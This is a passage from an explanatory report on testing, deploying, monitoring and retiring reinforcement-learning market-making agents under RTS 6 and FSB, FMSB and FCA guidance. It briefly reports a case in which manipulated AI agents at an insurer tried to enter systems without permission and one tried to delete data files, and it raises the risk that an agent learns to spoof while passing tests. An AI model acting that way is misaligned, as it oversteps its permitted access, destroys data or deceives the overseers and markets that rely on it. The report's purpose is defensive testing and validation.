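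The validators could train the market-making agent 20 times with different random seeds and compare each resulting policy with a simple fixed rule. If 18 policies beat the rule and two lose money, approving the best one still leaves the risk that the next retraining may produce another bad one. The validators also have to be able to reproduce the agent's decisions, which FMSB treats as a minimum. Some policies, such as Cheridito and Weiss's execution agent, draw their actions at random, so the same inputs can lead to different orders. For these policies, the firm has to store the random numbers as well as the inputs and the policy version.

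Validation can stop a firm from deploying a model. The FSB describes a large international bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the existing non-AI model. In tests, the new model was not consistently better, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use. Its greater complexity also made it harder to assess. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. The FSB's account does not indicate that the model used RL, but the same three problems could easily affect an RL agent.

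General guidance on models leaves out some questions that matter for RL. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes 17 questions for engineers to answer with evidence. These include whether the system can detect unfamiliar states, whether it has an automatic override, whether a person can take control and whether the records would explain a failure. Three engineers tried the questions on their own drone and ground-vehicle projects, and one acknowledged having no complete answer on detecting unfamiliar states. A validator would want to find that kind of gap before launch. The trial was small, did not involve finance and did not measure whether the questions made any system safer.

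### Tests before the first order

Under RTS 6, a firm that deploys or substantially updates an algorithm that leads to orders must have a clear method for developing and testing it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The method must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that the firm can switch it off where necessary. These tests must take place in an environment separate from the live trading system. The firm may use an exchange's or a supplier's environment, but it remains fully responsible for the results.

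The test environment for the market-making agent has to respond to the agent's orders, or the tests will have the same flaws as ordinary backtests. The firm can run the agent through recorded crises and invented ones, such as a day when every other market maker withdraws. Besides measuring profit, it should run its manipulation detectors on the simulated orders to check the agent's conduct.

A conformance test checks only that the program works properly with the exchange's order-matching system and can process the exchange's data. The firm must repeat it before a material update to the algorithm and when the exchange materially changes its systems. The test can catch a fault such as reading order sizes in the wrong units, but an agent with a bad trading policy can still pass.

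RTS 6 also requires firms to run a yearly stress test at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume they reached in the previous six months. This mainly tests the capacity of their systems. If a firm's busiest half hour had three times its average volume, the test covers six times the average, well short of the tenfold volume in the 2010 flash crash. Doubling the volume also doesn't remove the buyers, so the test reveals little about what a policy does without them.

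### Explaining the agent or monitoring its outputs

Validators may be unable to explain why a neural network chose a particular quote. FMSB argues that explaining complex models has practical limits, and that firms should concentrate on monitoring what the models do and on independent controls that match the risk. Its review reflects the views of practitioners among its members, who have an interest in its conclusion that there is no clear need for separate AI regulation. The review gives no figures on failures or on how often the controls worked.

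The review considers RL in two settings, including a currency dealer's trading system where it helps with execution and client pricing. In that system, language models turn news into signals and other models forecast prices. FMSB concludes that RL raises the model risk somewhat but that existing controls can manage it.

The other setting, the hypothetical case of two market makers mentioned earlier, is closer to the London firm's. The agents trade corporate bonds and keep learning from their own trades with little human input. FMSB considers the possible harm to the market high but thinks the types of risk are the same as those of other highly automated strategies. It concedes that, under current rules, this much autonomy would raise difficult questions about how to test such a system and whether its controls are reasonable.

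FMSB's argument works well for its own example, a price forecast, because the firm soon learns the actual price. But a quote has no correct value to compare it with. If the market-making agent stops quoting for a minute, the firm can't tell from the output alone whether the agent reacted to volatility or to a faulty input. The firm also sees outputs only for conditions that have occurred, so an agent that would keep buying throughout a crash can produce good outputs until a crash happens.

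The FSB warns that explanations can depend on assumptions, and that some explanation methods rely on additional models. A trader could easily accept an explanation that is plausible but wrong.

Validators can also change one input at a time and see how the agent responds. Suppose they show it the same price rise twice, once with no recent trades of its own and once just after it has bought ten lots. If it raises its bid equally both times, it may be treating its own market impact as new information, which is one of the failures in FMSB's bond example. Validators can run this test without understanding the agent's neural network, and it can reveal a problem they would not find by waiting for live outputs.

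The FSB lists such sensitivity tests among the controls that can compensate for a poor explanation, along with stricter limits on use, comparison with rival models and closer human scrutiny. If these can't reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, the FSB's draft describes firms considering a more explainable model, or one without AI, even if it performs worse. FMSB suggests only "further consideration" where gateway controls don't adequately limit a model. The FSB's approach is safer for a market-making agent because it includes a point at which the firm considers replacing the model.

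### The first live trades

In shadow running, the agent receives live data and calculates its quotes but sends no orders. At one decision a second, it makes 468,000 decisions for each share over four weeks. The firm can check that they arrive on time and match what the tested version would have done. It should also check when errors occur. If 0.5% of decisions are late, all 2,340 late decisions for each share may fall in the busiest minutes, when a late quote is most dangerous.

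Shadow running doesn't show which orders would have been filled, or how other traders would have reacted. The firm can only find that out with real orders, so it starts with very small ones. Before deployment, RTS 6 requires it to set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions, and the number of trading venues. The London firm might expand in four stages:

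| Stage | Shares traded | Limit per share | Largest total holding | Loss if every price moves 2 against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2 | 1 lot | 2 lots | 4 |
| First expansion | 5 | 5 lots | 25 lots | 50 |
| Second expansion | 10 | 20 lots | 200 lots | 400 |
| Full size | 20 | 50 lots | 1,000 lots | 2,000 |

The pilot can reveal faults in the agent's connections, records and order handling, but it reveals very little about market impact. Suppose the simulator predicts that buying one lot raises the price by 0.02, while unrelated price changes over the same interval have a standard deviation of 0.5. The firm would need about 10,000 trades to measure that effect to within 0.005. If impact grows in proportion to size, an order for 20 lots raises the price by 0.4, and 25 trades give the same relative precision. The firm can therefore check the simulator's prediction only as the agent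 trades in larger sizes, which is a good reason not to jump from the pilot to full size. If the measured impact is twice the prediction, the firm should return the agent to the previous stage.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose the agent now trades at full size for 250 days, about a year, without a serious failure. If it fails with probability p on any one day, and the days are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

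(1 − p)²⁵⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. The firm can therefore rule out a failure rate above 1.2% a day with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out a rate just below that, which would mean about three failures a year. A statistical shortcut for this calculation, the rule of three, puts the highest failure rate still compatible with n clean days at roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Daily failure rate the firm wants to rule out | Clean trading days needed | Years |
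|---|---|---|
| Above 1.2% | 250 | 1 |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 12 |
| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | 120 |

An agent that loses money on average can still have a profitable year. If the agent earns $20,000 on a normal day and a failure costs $3 million, a 1.2% chance of failure each day would cost an average of $36,000 a day, which is more than the agent earns.

Counting seconds instead of days doesn't improve the evidence. The year contains 5.85 million seconds of trading, so the rule allows one failure in every 1.95 million seconds, which is again about a 1.2% chance of failure a day. Counting each of the 20 shares separately doesn't help much either, because the same policy trades them all and could fail in all of them at once.

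Assuming that the days are independent is also optimistic. If only two of the 250 days were crises, the firm has only two crisis days without a failure, and an agent that fails on 78% of such days would still have a 5% chance of getting through both. (This figure needs the exact calculation, because with so few days the shortcut gives a failure rate above 100%.) Simulated crises can add thousands more days, but only of the kinds the simulator can produce.

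A long record without incidents is a poor basis for raising an agent's limits. It is better for a firm to consider how much it would lose if the agent failed at the new limits, because it can estimate that loss much more precisely than the probability of failure.

### Rehearsing the handover

A firm that waits for real failures will also learn very little about its supervision. It can create them instead by injecting faults, which means deliberately breaking part of the system and recording what happens. The first drills belong in the test environment, before any live trading. For the market-making agent, they might include these:

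| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The price feed freezes while the agent holds 45 lots | The supervising program cancels the agent's orders within a set time |
| Confirmations of trades stop arriving | The gateway blocks new purchases, using its own count |
| The fallback program crashes just after it takes over | The kill switch cancels its orders and alerts a trader |
| The exchange doesn't confirm a cancellation | The trader's screen still shows the order as open |
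| A share reaches a new high, with nothing else wrong | The agent keeps trading |

The last drill tests for needless handovers. In the others, the firm should record how long each step took and how large the position became, because a handover that works after 40 seconds may still be too late. Starting with 45 lots matters because a fallback that works with an empty inventory may fail with a nearly full one. The firm should also test returning control to the agent, including whether the agent's records match the exchange's when it resumes.

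The firm should run a few of the drills that need people without warning, at lunchtime or when the usual team is away. RTS 6 requires firms to review and test their business continuity arrangements every year, and these must cover scenarios such as the loss of staff, suppliers, systems or critical data.

One drill a year is too few to show that a handover is reliable. By the rule of three, even 60 drills without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. If real handovers happened once a year, collecting 60 would take 60 years, but a firm could run 60 automated drills in a simulator in an afternoon. The results apply only to the faults injected, so the staff who choose those faults should include people who did not design the supervisor.

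Deliberately trying to break a system can uncover behaviour that routine tests miss. DIGIT reports a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer discovered this before the agents, which were not trading agents, could do any damage.

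### Monitoring, retraining and withdrawal

Once the agent is trading at full size, the firm compares its behaviour, as well as its profit, with what the validators saw. Suppose the agent held an average of 12 lots per stock in testing but has held 19 over the last month. It is still within its limit of 50, and it may well be earning more because it is taking more risk. The firm should find out why the agent is holding more before a fall in the market leads to larger losses.

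RTS 6 also requires each firm to carry out a yearly assessment of its algorithms, approval process, continuity arrangements and compliance with the rules. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit (if the firm has one) audits it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. The US guidance sets no fixed interval and lets the timing depend on the model and how often it changes.

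A yearly report is poorly suited to an RL agent that the firm retrains every week, because it might examine only one of the year's 52 versions. Each version would trade for only five days, and five days without a failure aren't enough to rule out a failure rate of 45% a day. The firm therefore has to validate the retraining process and run automatic tests on every new version before it trades.

#### When retraining makes a new model

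RTS 6 requires new authorisation for a "substantial update", and a record of what each material change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. A reviewer can check a change to ordinary software by reading the changed lines of code, but retraining may change how an agent trades without changing any code.

A better test is to compare how the old and new policies behave. The firm can keep a library of 10,000 recorded market states, run both policies on all of them and count how often their quotes differ noticeably. If the policies disagree in only 2% of states, but all 200 of those are among the library's 300 crisis states, they disagree in two thirds of crisis states. The firm should therefore set a separate threshold for disagreement in crisis states and send any version that exceeds it back to the validators as a new model.

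Small changes can also accumulate. If each weekly version may shift the agent's average quote by up to half a cent, ten versions can shift it by five cents without any of them failing the test. Firms should therefore compare each new version with the last one that people approved, not last week's. This is harder with an agent that learns continuously, because it has no separate versions to compare. The FSB's draft calls for more frequent and intensive monitoring of models that update themselves, and for alerts to the people who rely on them. A firm could also save a copy of the policy every evening and test it overnight.

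An agent with a different reward, new inputs, new permitted actions or a new market should always count as a new model, whatever the comparison shows. Nasdaq follows a similar principle when it retrains its waiting-time model.

#### Taking the agent out of service

A firm may withdraw an agent because it has breached a threshold, the exchange has changed its rules or a simpler program now performs as well. The firm has to close the agent's positions, remove its permission to trade, delete it from every live server and check that no other system still calls it. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 came from a disused function it had left on its servers. The firm should keep the agent's inventory entry, marked as retired, along with its final policy and records, in case a regulator later asks about a trade.

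### What the FCA found at ten firms

Outsiders can't easily tell how closely firms follow such a process. The best recent evidence is the UK FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025). The FCA chose firms of different sizes and read each one's latest RTS 6 self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents. It then requested data and held meetings about the points that needed a closer look.

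Deployment was one of the stronger areas. Firms introduced algorithms slowly and in phases, and the FCA praised small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many firms reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one when they took it to a new market. Most kept complete inventories, and many recorded each algorithm's intended behaviour, its owner and the people allowed to operate it. Some quickly added new market crises to their test data. Most clearly defined what counted as a material change, and a few looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. This check would be especially useful for retrained agents.

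Other firms were much weaker. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. Some firms had not documented what counted as a material change. Compliance staff at some firms lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how an algorithm traded, and some firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms had a poor understanding of how the suppliers had developed them. Simulation tests at some firms were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions.

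Some firms mainly tested whether an algorithm worked and left closer scrutiny of misconduct to surveillance after trading. This weakness is particularly serious for RL, because an agent that had learned to spoof could pass such tests with excellent results.

The FCA's review doesn't mention RL, and it gives too few numbers to show how common each weakness is. The FCA also relied largely on the firms' own documents. A firm with a well-written validation report may still have a fallback that fails when the price feed freezes, and the FCA doesn't report having tested for this.

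The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, states that the FCA had asked two of them for attestations, which are formal statements that a firm has made or will make the required improvements. By September 2025 the FCA had sent no further data requests on the subject.
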